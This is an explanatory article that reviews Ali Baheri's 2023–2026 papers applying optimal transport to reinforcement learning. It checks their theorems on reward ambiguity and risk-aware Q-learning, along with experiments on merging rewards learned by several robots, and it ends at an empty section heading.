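# Ali Baheri's use of optimal transport in reinforcement learning and reward learning

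## Baheri's papers and the ideas they use

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one probability distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent such as a robot or a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Ali Baheri, an engineer at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), has applied optimal transport to reinforcement learning since 2023, in about ten papers on inferring rewards from behaviour, avoiding risk and coordinating several agents.

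Baheri is an assistant professor in RIT's Department of Mechanical Engineering (RIT, *Baheri awarded grant for safety of symmetry-aware AI systems*, 2026). He leads RIT's Safe AI Lab and was previously a visiting scholar at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (MDPI, *Author Biographies*). Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs the Stanford laboratory (Stanford HAI, *Mykel Kochenderfer*), wrote one of the papers with him.

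### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning problem has states, the situations the agent can be in, and actions, the things it can do there. For a robot crossing a warehouse floor of square cells, the state is the cell it stands on, and the actions are moves to a neighbouring cell. Each action brings the robot to a new state, partly by chance (the wheels may slip), and gives it a numerical reward, such as minus 1 for every step and plus 10 at the loading bay. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$ is the sum of the rewards, with later ones reduced by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1.

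Q-learning, which two of Baheri's papers on risk modify, finds such a policy by keeping a table of estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each time the agent moves from $s$ to a next state $s'$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

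The bracket is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted best entry at the next state) and the old entry. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference added to the old entry. For example, if the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry at the next state is 4, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the entry moves halfway there, to 3.3.

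Transport needs distributions to compare, and a policy supplies one through the places it takes the agent. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, the October 2026 survey from the University of Warwick that is the main independent account of this work, define a policy's visitation distribution as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots\right],$$

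where $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The formula gives the share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair, with early visits counting for more; the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and a robot starts in cell A, moves to cell B and stays there, each cell has a share of one half. The expected return is the average reward under this distribution divided by $1-\gamma$, so two policies with the same visitation distribution are equally good under any reward function. Baheri (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory*, uses the long-run share of time in each state, without discounting. The same robot would then have all of its visits at B.

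For many tasks, it is hard to write a reward function by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function that an expert's observed behaviour appears to optimise. One common method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the expert follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, and picks the reward function that makes the observed paths most likely. Millard and Baheri (2026) use this method in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. In their grid-world test, the features are the distances to the goal and to the nearest obstacle, so the learner has to find only two weights.

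Behaviour alone rarely determines the reward function, because many reward functions explain it equally well. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. This reward ambiguity matters for giving a machine the intended goal, because a robot that has inferred the wrong reward may copy the expert faithfully in the warehouse where it watched but pursue a different goal in another warehouse.

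### Optimal transport

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in the 18th century, to find how to move soil with the least effort. His version sends everything at one point to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich's 20th-century version allows what is at one point to be split among several destinations, which is necessary if, for example, one pile has to become two.

Write $\mu$ and $\nu$ for two probability distributions and $d(x,y)$ for the distance between points $x$ and $y$. A transport plan $\Gamma$ lists how much probability to move from each $x$ to each $y$. It has to use up all of $\mu$ and produce exactly $\nu$. On a finite set of points, the $p$-Wasserstein distance is

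$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \left(\min_{\Gamma}\ \sum_{x,y} d(x,y)^p\,\Gamma(x,y)\right)^{1/p},$$

with $p$ usually 1 or 2. For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum.

If one distribution has all its probability at position 0 on a line and another has all of it at position 1, the only transport plan moves everything by one unit, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. If the second distribution is at position 10 instead, the distance is 10. Total variation, a standard alternative, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability at each point, and it is 1 in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice in machine learning, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities and is infinite in both cases.

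With several piles, the minimum in the formula matters because more than one plan can produce the same target. Suppose half the probability sits at 0 and half at 10, and the target is half at 1 and half at 11. Moving each half one step to the right gives an average distance of 1. Moving the half at 0 to 11 and the half at 10 to 1 also produces the target, but the average distance is 10. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 1.

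The ground cost is the cost of moving one unit of probability from one point to another, and the user chooses it. Two cells on either side of a warehouse wall may be half a metre apart in a straight line but forty metres apart for a robot that has to drive round the wall, so the choice between straight-line and driving distance may change the optimal plan. Baheri uses squared straight-line distance in the risk-aware paper and doesn't take the final square root, so the example with positions 0 and 10 would give 100.

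Finding the lowest-cost plan exactly is slow. For distributions on $N$ points, the running time of standard algorithms grows roughly as $N^3 \log N$. The Sinkhorn approximation adds an entropy term to the cost, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\,\|\,\mu\otimes\nu)$, which penalises a plan for departing from the one that pairs starting points and destinations at random. A simple procedure then finds the best plan by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix, and each round takes time proportional to $N^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the plan is blurred and hardly reflects the ground cost, and if it is too small, the procedure becomes slow and numerically fragile. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the smoothed cost of moving a distribution onto itself is generally not zero, so a learning penalty built on it can keep driving updates after the two distributions already match.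 The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting the self-cost.

A Wasserstein barycentre is an average of distributions in this geometry, the distribution $\mu$ that minimises $\sum_i \alpha_i W_2^2(\mu,\mu_i)$ for given distributions $\mu_i$ and weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. Other powers $p$ work in the same way. If one distribution has all its probability at 0 and another has all of it at 10, their equal-weight barycentre has all of it at 5, whereas ordinary averaging leaves half at 0 and half at 10. Millard and Baheri use barycentres to merge reward functions that several robots have learned in slightly different environments. Since a reward function is not a probability distribution, they first shift its values until all are positive and then divide by the total.

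### The case for transport

Baheri's argument starts from the distances between states. A comparison between policies should reflect these distances, because an agent that strays one cell from where it should be is doing better than one that strays ten. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this difference, but total variation does not. *Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, 2023) extends the idea to reward functions. If each candidate reward is a point in a space where similar rewards are close together, one can measure how widely the candidates spread and look for a central one. *The Synergy Between Optimal Transport Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri and Kochenderfer, 2024) applies the same reasoning to teams, using the distance between two agents' visitation distributions to indicate how much their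 behaviour differs.

Baheri also objects to measures of risk that rely on what he calls "isolated statistics". Earlier work on risk-aware learning borrowed two such statistics from finance. Value at risk is a loss that the agent exceeds only with some small probability, and conditional value at risk is the average loss in those worst cases. Two policies can have the same value for either statistic even if the agent spends its time in quite different states under each, whereas a transport cost depends on the whole distribution of states.

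The other consideration is overlap between the learner's states and the expert's, to which Zhu and colleagues give the most weight. An agent that has just begun to imitate an expert often visits states the expert never entered. The Kullback–Leibler divergence may then be infinite, and a neural network trained to tell learner from expert may separate them so easily that its output gives the learner almost no guidance on how to improve. The optimal transport distance still measures how far the learner's states are from the expert's, so it can distinguish a small improvement from none.

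Comparing whole distributions is the weakest of these advantages, because it distinguishes transport from value at risk but not from total variation or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The financial measures also apply to the returns an agent collects, while Baheri's transport cost applies to the states it visits. The remaining advantages, geometry and overlap, both depend on a ground cost that fits the task. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dong, Omori and Ross in which simple proximity-based methods matched transport at labelling rewards across broad benchmarks, which suggests that a good notion of distance is sometimes enough without a transport plan.

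Computation is the other limit, as Baheri acknowledges in several papers. The Sinkhorn procedure stores a transport cost for every pair of points. Millard and Baheri divided the states and actions of a simple pendulum into 3,360 points, which gives more than 11 million pairs. On harder tasks they had to use a coarse grid, and their method did noticeably worse than simply averaging the robots' reward parameters.

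### The papers from 2023 to 2026

Baheri's first two transport papers are theoretical, and the one with Kochenderfer sets out proposals. Later papers developed algorithms. Shahrooei and Baheri (2024) built the risk idea into Q-learning in *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning*, and *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended it to temporal-difference learning, the wider family of step-by-step value updates that includes Q-learning.

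Two papers concern actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. *Wasserstein Adaptive Value Estimation for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, Shahrooei and Salgarkar, 2025) uses a Wasserstein penalty to make training more stable. *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025) uses a barycentre of policies to guide exploration. *Wasserstein-Barycenter Consensus for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, 2025) deals with cooperating agents and draws each agent's policy towards the barycentre of the team's policies.

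The workshop venues below come from Baheri's *Curriculum Vitae*, where he lists the paper with Kochenderfer as not peer-reviewed. The years are those of each paper's first preprint.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Baheri, risk-aware learning | Workshop at IROS 2023, a robotics conference | Can transport steer an agent towards safer states? | Theorems |
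| 2023 | Baheri, reward ambiguity | Workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference | How far apart are the rewards that explain the same behaviour? | Theorems |
| 2024 | Baheri and Kochenderfer | Preprint | Where could transport help several agents learn together? | Proposals |
| 2024 | *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning* | Workshop at RSS 2024, a robotics conference | Does a transport term make Q-learning safer? | Simulation |
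| 2025 | *Wasserstein Adaptive Value Estimation for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* | Learning for Dynamics and Control 2025 | Does a Wasserstein penalty stabilise training? | Simulation |
| 2025 | *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* | Preprint | Does transport make temporal-difference learning safer? | Simulation |
| 2025 | *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic* | Preprint | Can a barycentre of policies improve exploration? | Simulation |
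| 2025 | *Wasserstein-Barycenter Consensus for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | American Control Conference 2026 | Does a shared barycentre help agents cooperate? | Proof-of-concept simulation |
| 2026 | Millard and Baheri | Learning for Dynamics and Control 2026 | Can a barycentre merge rewards learned by separate robots? | Theorems and simulation |

Millard and Baheri also cite a 2025 paper by Salgarkar and Baheri on coordinating several agents with Wasserstein trust regions, which limit how far a policy may move in one update.

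## Theorems about reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell partly characterised reward ambiguity in 2000. Among later approaches, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning selects one reward function, while Bayesian methods assign a probability to each candidate. In his October 2023 paper, Baheri proposes measuring how far apart the candidates are and finding a central one. The paper has four theorems, with proofs in a supplement, and no experiments.

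### The distance between two rewards

Baheri starts from the set $R(\pi^*)$ of reward functions that lead to the expert's policy $\pi^*$. A map $\Phi$ turns each of them into a point in Wasserstein space, the space of probability distributions with the Wasserstein distance between them. For $N$ candidates, the measure of ambiguity is the average distance over all pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} W_p(R_i, R_j)$$

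The centroid is the candidate with the smallest total distance to the others:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W \in \Phi(R(\pi^*))} \ \sum_{W_i \in \Phi(R(\pi^*))} \mathcal{W}(W, W_i)$$

Suppose candidates A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart. The ambiguity is 2, and the centroid is B, whose distances to A and C add up to 3. Baheri intends the centroid as a benchmark, a reward that can represent the whole set when the data don't determine a single reward.

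Baheri gives no formula for $\Phi$, and two readings fit the paper. In the first, a reward function becomes a distribution over state-action pairs, with more probability where the reward is higher, as in Millard and Baheri's 2026 paper. Transport then compares where the rewards of two functions are located, so a reward at cell 0 is closer to one at cell 1 than to one at cell 10. In the second, each reward function becomes a single point with all the probability, and the ground cost is some distance between functions. There is only one way to move all the probability from one point to another, so the Wasserstein distance equals the ground cost and transport adds nothing.

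In the proofs of the third and fourth theorems, Baheri uses a formula that fits only the second reading:

$$W_p(R_1,R_2) = \left(\int |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s,a)|^p \, ds\, da\right)^{1/p}$$

This is the ordinary $L^p$ distance, which compares two functions value by value, without a transport plan. The distance between a reward at cell 0 and one at cell 1 is the same as between a reward at cell 0 and one at cell 10, so it lacks the sensitivity to geometry that motivated the use of transport.

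### Convergence to the true reward

In the first theorem, Baheri claims that the reward $R_n$ inferred from $n$ demonstrations approaches the expert's true reward as $n$ grows, so that $W_p(R_n, R_{\text{true}}) \to 0$. He says this holds "under certain regularity conditions" but doesn't list them. If the claim were right, enough data would remove the ambiguity.

The proof first assumes that rewards have an upper limit. Baheri infers that the candidate reward functions lie in a compact space, where every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a limit. With enough demonstrations, the learner's policy behaves like the expert's, so he argues that their expected rewards also agree. He concludes that the limit must be the true reward, but this doesn't follow, because other reward functions produce the same behaviour.

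Suppose the learner infers exactly twice the true reward. Every policy's return doubles, the best policy is still the best, and no number of demonstrations from an optimal expert can expose the error. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is a less obvious case. It gives each state a number $h(s)$, the potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

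Let cell B have potential 5 and every other cell 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering B adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the visit adds nothing to the return. Over a whole path, the extra terms cancel except for $-h(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. If that state has potential 0, even the expected returns agree. The learner can therefore satisfy the intermediate step of Baheri's proof and still learn the wrong reward function.

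Observing an optimal expert leaves more ambiguity about the reward than scaling and shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that even complete knowledge of the optimal actions in every state determines the reward only up to changes that keep those same actions optimal. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example of how this can cause problems. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learner infers the order A, C, B. The agent still correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

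Stronger assumptions would rescue the theorem. One is an expert who makes mistakes in a known way, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, at a known noise level. The frequency of a worse action then reveals how much worse it is, which fixes the scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping remains undetermined even so. (So do shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the average the same, but these can't arise when the reward depends only on state and action, as in Baheri's paper.)

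To remove shaping ambiguity as well, one could restrict the learner to a family of rewards that contains the true reward and in which no two members differ by shaping. Demonstrations from several environments with different dynamics also narrow the candidates. The proofs by Skalse and colleagues cover finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, 2026) extends identifiability results to general Borel spaces, which include continuous spaces.

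### The centroid

Baheri's second theorem concerns finitely many candidates in a compact space of reward functions. He claims that some reward function minimises the sum of distances to them, and that it is unique if the ground metric "induces strict convexity". The existence claim is correct, since a continuous function on a compact space reaches its minimum. Compactness requires bounded rewards, because otherwise one could keep doubling them. The minimum is taken over all reward functions, whereas the earlier formula included only those consistent with the expert, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this centroid explains the expert's behaviour.

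The reward that minimises the sum of distances may not be unique. For example, two rewards might differ at a single state-action pair, where one gives 0 and the other 10. A reward of 3 at that pair has distances 3 and 7, and a reward of 5 has distances 5 and 5, so both sums are 10. Every value between 0 and 10 is a minimiser. Baheri argues in his proof that the distance to a fixed point is strictly convex along any line, but it grows linearly along a line through that point. One could assume that the sum of distances is strictly convex, but that nearly assumes uniqueness. Squaring the distances gives a unique minimiser in this example, with a sum of 58 for a reward of 3 and 50 for a reward of 5. Zhu and colleagues note that, without the squares, Baheri's centroid is a median rather than a barycentre.

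### Noise and dimension

Baheri's third theorem claims that the rewards inferred from clean and from noisy demonstrations differ by at most some constant $C(\varepsilon)$ at noise level $\varepsilon$. In the proof, he calls the difference $g(\varepsilon,s,a)$, assumes that a function $h(\varepsilon)$ bounds it, and sets $C(\varepsilon) = h(\varepsilon)$, so he assumes the bound he set out to prove.

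A finite bound is also easy to obtain. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two reward functions can differ by more than 1 at any state-action pair, however bad the demonstrations. The method is usefully robust only if the bound shrinks to zero with the noise, and for some learners it doesn't. One such learner assumes that an expert takes every optimal action some of the time and never takes any other. If an expert who always turned right now turns left once in a thousand times, or even once in a million, the learner concludes that left and right are equally good.

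The fourth theorem is that the average pairwise distance rises with $d$, the number of state-action pairs. This is plausible, because larger problems leave more room for rival explanations, but the proof is informal. Baheri argues that a larger space is more diverse, that the variance of the rewards "should also increase", and that distances typically grow with variance. His definitions also change between the theorem and the proof. The theorem averages over a finite set of rewards, while the proof requires the set to have positive measure, which a finite set normally does not. In the proof, $d$ also becomes the number of coordinates of a continuous space.

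An $L^p$ distance grows with the number of coordinates whether or not ambiguity does. Suppose two reward functions give each pair an independent random value, uniform between 0 and 1. The squared difference at one pair averages 1/6, so the root-mean-square distance is $\sqrt{d/6}$, which is 1 for six pairs and 10 for 600. The functions disagree no more at any particular pair; the sum just has more terms. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the distance at about 0.41. (The example ignores the requirement that both rewards explain the same expert.)

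With a real transport distance, the result can reverse. If we turn the same random rewards into distributions over the cells of a room and make the grid finer, the random highs and lows average out within each small area. Both distributions approach the uniform one, so the Wasserstein distance between them falls towards zero.

Baheri is also concerned that a single point in Wasserstein space may oversimplify a reward with several peaks, such as one for a map with two good destinations. He suggests using several points or clusters, which would need more computation and would leave open how an agent should choose between the peaks. He calls testing on real problems "essential" to judging the framework.

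### Distances that ignore scaling and shaping

Zhu and colleagues point out that Baheri's measure depends on how one represents a reward, and that shaping changes it unless the map $\Phi$ treats shaped rewards as equivalent. Scaling also changes it. Under the $L^p$ formula, doubling every candidate reward doubles the measured ambiguity, although the policies keep their order. Turning rewards into probabilities doesn't necessarily remove the effect of scaling. For example, adding 1 to each reward and dividing by the total turns (0, 1) into (1/3, 2/3), but turns the doubled rewards (0, 2) into (1/4, 3/4).

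Other researchers had already built a distance that avoids this. Gleave and colleagues call theirs EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a standard form. Write $m(x)$ for the average reward on leaving state $x$ when one draws the action and the next state at random from fixed distributions, and $\bar m$ for the average of $m$ over states drawn in the same way. The standard form is

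$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

Any shaping term cancels in this form. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. A reward and its double have correlation 1 and distance 0, and a reward and its negative have distance 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one reward when the other is the true one. The limit is useful only if the comparison covers the transitions that the agent will encounter. Gleave and colleagues also extend this result to continuous spaces, using a Wasserstein distance between distributions of transitions rather than between rewards.

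Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further. They show why plain distances mislead in both directions: a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite order. A STARC distance puts each reward into a standard form, divides by its size and only then measures the difference. One standard form, averaged over next states, is

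$$R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s'),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy. Shaping lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by exactly $h(s)$, so it drops out. The distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank every pair of policies the same way, and it limits the worst possible loss of return from above and below.

In the *STARC* experiments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and lost return was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. EPIC has the advantage of not depending on the environment's dynamics.

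Either distance could replace the Wasserstein distance in Baheri's formula for average ambiguity. With STARC, the average would be zero exactly when all the candidates rank policies the same way, which is much closer to what he wanted to measure. Computing this average would not require optimal transport.

### Merging rewards from several robots

In January 2026, Millard and Baheri applied transport between rewards to federated inverse reinforcement learning, in which several robots learn a common reward without sharing their demonstrations. Each robot runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on its own data and sends only its reward weights to a server. The server evaluates each reward function on a shared grid, turns the results into distributions and computes their barycentre with the Sinkhorn approximation. A least-squares fit then converts the barycentre back into weights.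 The whole procedure runs once, whereas ordinary federated learning repeats its merging step over many rounds. The main baseline is the usual federated method of averaging the weights.

In the first grid-world experiment, the robots faced different obstacle layouts and up to a 10% chance of slipping. The table gives average success rates in per cent in the robots' own environments and in new ones.

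| Grid | Robots | Own: unmerged | Own: averaged | Own: barycentre | New: averaged | New: barycentre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 3 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| 10×10 | 10 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 89.1 | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| 20×20 | 20 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |

The barycentre did better in every row, by 3 to 8 percentage points, but each gap is smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 7 to 23 points. Millard and Baheri report the largest gains on the 20×20 grid, which is true in new environments, but in the robots' own environments that grid had the smallest gain.

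A second experiment better shows why merging by barycentre might help. It used ten robots on a 5×5 grid, with three random seeds, and varied how many were undertrained. When all were fully trained, both methods scored 82.0% in the robots' own environments. When half were undertrained, the barycentre scored 85.3%, compared with 80.2% for averaging. The barycentre also produced higher returns in two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with six robots each. The advantage faded in a lunar-landing task and in one with a two-link pendulum, where the grid had to be coarse.

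The theory is weaker than the abstract, in which Millard and Baheri write that they prove the barycentre "more faithful" than averaging. Neither of their theorems mentions averaging. The first assumes that robot $i$'s reward is within $\varepsilon_i$ of one true reward, and concludes that the error of the merged reward is at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i \varepsilon_i},$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are the robots' weights and $C$ depends on the grid and the size of the rewards. Averaging has a simple bound of its own. Because the rewards are weighted sums of features, averaging the weights averages the reward functions, and the triangle inequality limits the error to $\sum_i \alpha_i \varepsilon_i$. If every robot's error falls by a factor of 100, the bound for averaging also falls by 100, but the bound for the barycentre falls only by 10. These are upper limits, so they don't show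 that averaging works better in practice, but they give no theoretical reason to prefer the barycentre.

The experiments don't test the 2023 theorems either. Millard and Baheri assume that every robot is already close to one true reward, which sets reward ambiguity aside, and the learner in their grid worlds has only two weights to find. They don't collect rival rewards for a single expert, measure the spread of such rewards, or check whether the inferred reward converges as demonstrations accumulate. The undertrained robots come closest to testing the third theorem, but their demonstrations were no noisier than the others'; the learning algorithm just ran for fewer steps. The results do support a more modest version of the centroid idea, that a geometric average of several learned rewards can guide behaviour better than an average of their weights when the grid is fine enough.

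### Transport between trajectories

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) examines a different use of optimal transport from the one Baheri proposes, although its original title in June 2025, *Is Optimal Transport Necessary for Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, suggests a direct test of his proposal. The paper studies methods that transport the states of a learner's trajectory onto those of an expert's, giving a learner's state a higher reward when its transport cost is lower. The simplest alternative in the paper rewards each state for being close to the nearest expert state, with no transport plan.

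On 23 datasets of recorded behaviour, with one learning algorithm, the nearest-state rule had higher total scores than transport on simulated locomotion (679 to 662) and mazes (404 to 385), but a lower one on hand manipulation (129 to 137). In nine robotic manipulation tasks where the agent had to collect its own experience, the nearest-state rule never succeeded, while plain transport succeeded 44% of the time on average. A likely reason is that a transport plan has to use all the expert's states, so an agent can't get a high reward by staying near the first one. Dong and colleagues reached 49% without transport, using a rule that matched the agent's and expert's trajectories step by step in time and smoothed the rewards.

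These results concern distances between trajectories, so they neither support nor refute Baheri's claims about distances between reward functions. The same method applies to reward functions, where one would compare optimal transport with the simplest distance that respects the structure of the problem. For reward ambiguity, that distance is EPIC or STARC, and neither of Baheri's two papers makes the comparison.

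## Risk-aware learning: theorems and simulation experiments

In September 2023, Baheri proposed judging an agent's safety by where it spends its time. Someone who knows the task writes down a risk distribution $P_r$ over the states, which, despite its name, puts more probability on safer states. For a warehouse robot, most of the probability might lie in the middle of wide aisles and little of it beside the shelves. The agent then looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high return $G$ while its visitation distribution $P_\pi$ stays close to $P_r$:

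$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \lambda\, D(P_\pi, P_r)$$

Here $D$ is the minimum transport cost between the two distributions, with squared distance as the ground cost. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how much return the agent should give up to lower the transport cost by one unit. Baheri presents the penalty as adaptable because a user can change the risk distribution to suit a new task.

### The 2023 update and theorems

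To find such a policy, Baheri subtracts a cost from the reward in the Q-learning update. If $e$ is the difference between the new estimate and the old entry in ordinary Q-learning, the update becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[e - \lambda C(s)\right].$$

Baheri describes $C(s)$ as the transport cost from state $s$ but sets it equal to $D(P_\pi,P_r)$, which is one number for the whole policy. Zhu and colleagues note that he doesn't specify how to divide this number among the states, and what the agent learns depends on the division. If $C(s)$ is the same in every state and the task never ends, the penalty lowers every Q-value by $\lambda C/(1-\gamma)$. The ranking of actions in each state doesn't change, so the agent learns the same policy as ordinary Q-learning.

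$C(s)$ could also mean the cost of moving all the probability from $s$ to the risk distribution. Take three states at positions 0, 5 and 10, with a risk distribution split evenly between 0 and 10. From state 0, half the probability has to move 10 units, so the cost is 0.5 × 10² = 50, and state 10 has the same cost by symmetry. From state 5, all the probability moves 5 units, so the cost is 5² = 25. The penalty is therefore smallest in the only state that has zero probability under the risk distribution. A sounder choice for $C(s)$ would be the rate at which the total cost rises when the policy spends slightly more time in $s$.

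The paper has four theorems about the objective and no experiments. The first is that the policy with the lowest transport cost is "safer", meaning that its state distribution is closer to the risk distribution. Baheri measures closeness by transport cost, so this restates his definition and doesn't imply that the agent has fewer accidents. Suppose cell 1 is a pit, cells 0 and 10 are safe, and the risk distribution puts 90% on cell 0 and 10% on cell 10. With squared distance as the ground cost, an agent that is always in the pit has a transport cost of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9, while one that is always at cell 10 has a cost of 90. The pit gets the lower cost because it is next to a safe cell. Total variation, which ignores distance, ranks the two agents correctly, at 1 for the pit and 0.9 for cell 10. A ground cost with a large enough penalty for moving probability out of the pit would also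 correct the ranking.

The second theorem states that the best value with the penalty is no higher than the best value without it, which follows because the penalty is never negative. Baheri subtracts the penalty at every step in this theorem but only once in the objective. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum of the penalties is ten times as large as the single penalty, so the same $\lambda$ gives a much more cautious agent.

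Raising $\lambda$ never moves the optimal policy further from the risk distribution, which is the third theorem, and it holds. Let policy 1 be optimal for $\lambda_1$ and policy 2 for a smaller $\lambda_2$, with expected returns $R_1$ and $R_2$ and transport costs $D_1$ and $D_2$. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own $\lambda$:

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 D_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 D_2, \qquad R_2 - \lambda_2 D_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 D_1.$$

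Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)(D_2-D_1) \ge 0$, so $D_1 \le D_2$. A user can therefore use $\lambda$ to control how cautious the agent is, at least if the agent finds the true optimum. The same argument works for any penalty, including total variation.

The fourth theorem is false. In it, Baheri claims that the policy with the lowest transport cost also makes the most visits to states near the risk distribution. A state counts as near if moving all the probability from that state to the risk distribution costs no more than a threshold $\delta$. In the example with states at 0, 5 and 10, a threshold of 30 makes state 5 the only near state. If the agent can jump directly between 0 and 10, a policy that alternates between them matches the risk distribution exactly, with a transport cost of zero. But it never visits state 5, so it makes far fewer visits to near states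 than a policy that stays at 5.

The proof goes wrong when Baheri asserts that the agent's visits over any finite period are at least as close to the risk distribution as its long-run visits. After one step of the alternating policy, all the visits are at one end, so the transport cost is 50, although the long-run cost is zero. He attributes the property to the triangle inequality, which squared distance doesn't satisfy. The squared distance from 0 to 10 is 100, but the squared distances from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 add up to only 50.

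### The 2024 grid-world test

Zahra Shahrooei, also at RIT, and Baheri put the idea into practice in *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning*. They give an explicit cost for each move. If the optimal plan $\Gamma^*$ for turning the visitation distribution into the risk distribution moves an amount $\Gamma^*(s,s')$ from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$C(s,s') = \Gamma^*(s,s')\,\|s-s'\|^2.$$

The new update adds $\beta C(s,s')$ to the reward, where $\beta$ is a positive weight, instead of subtracting a cost. The agent earns a bonus for moving in the direction the plan moves probability. The algorithm sets each bonus to zero after the agent collects it, so the agent gets no bonus for repeating a move. It computes a new plan at the end of the episode.

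The test used a 15 by 15 grid with obstacles. The agent received −10 for hitting an obstacle, 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for other moves. To build the risk distribution, Shahrooei and Baheri gave each cell a safety value of 1 and subtracted 0.3 for every border or obstacle next to it, except at the goal. A transport plan for 225 cells has 50,625 entries, but the agent moves only between neighbouring cells, so at most 840 of those entries can produce a bonus.

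Over 500 episodes and five random seeds, the agent hit obstacles 30% less often than ordinary Q-learning and converged about 150 episodes sooner. Its episodes also shortened faster. The reported return was higher too, but Shahrooei and Baheri acknowledge that this is expected because the bonus is never negative. The returns aren't comparable, since one agent receives extra reward for the same behaviour.

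Collisions are a fairer measure, but a learning agent usually has most of its collisions early in training, so an agent that learns faster will have fewer in total even if its final policy is no safer. The risk distribution also contains information about the obstacles that the Q-learning agent had to discover. A better comparison would give ordinary Q-learning a simple penalty of the same size for being next to an obstacle. If that did as well, the gain would come from the information about the obstacles rather than from optimal transport.

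Shahrooei and Baheri write that the main limitations include needing an accurate risk distribution and having to recompute the plan after every episode. Zhu and colleagues add that a poor risk distribution can push learning in the wrong direction.

### Unpredictability as risk

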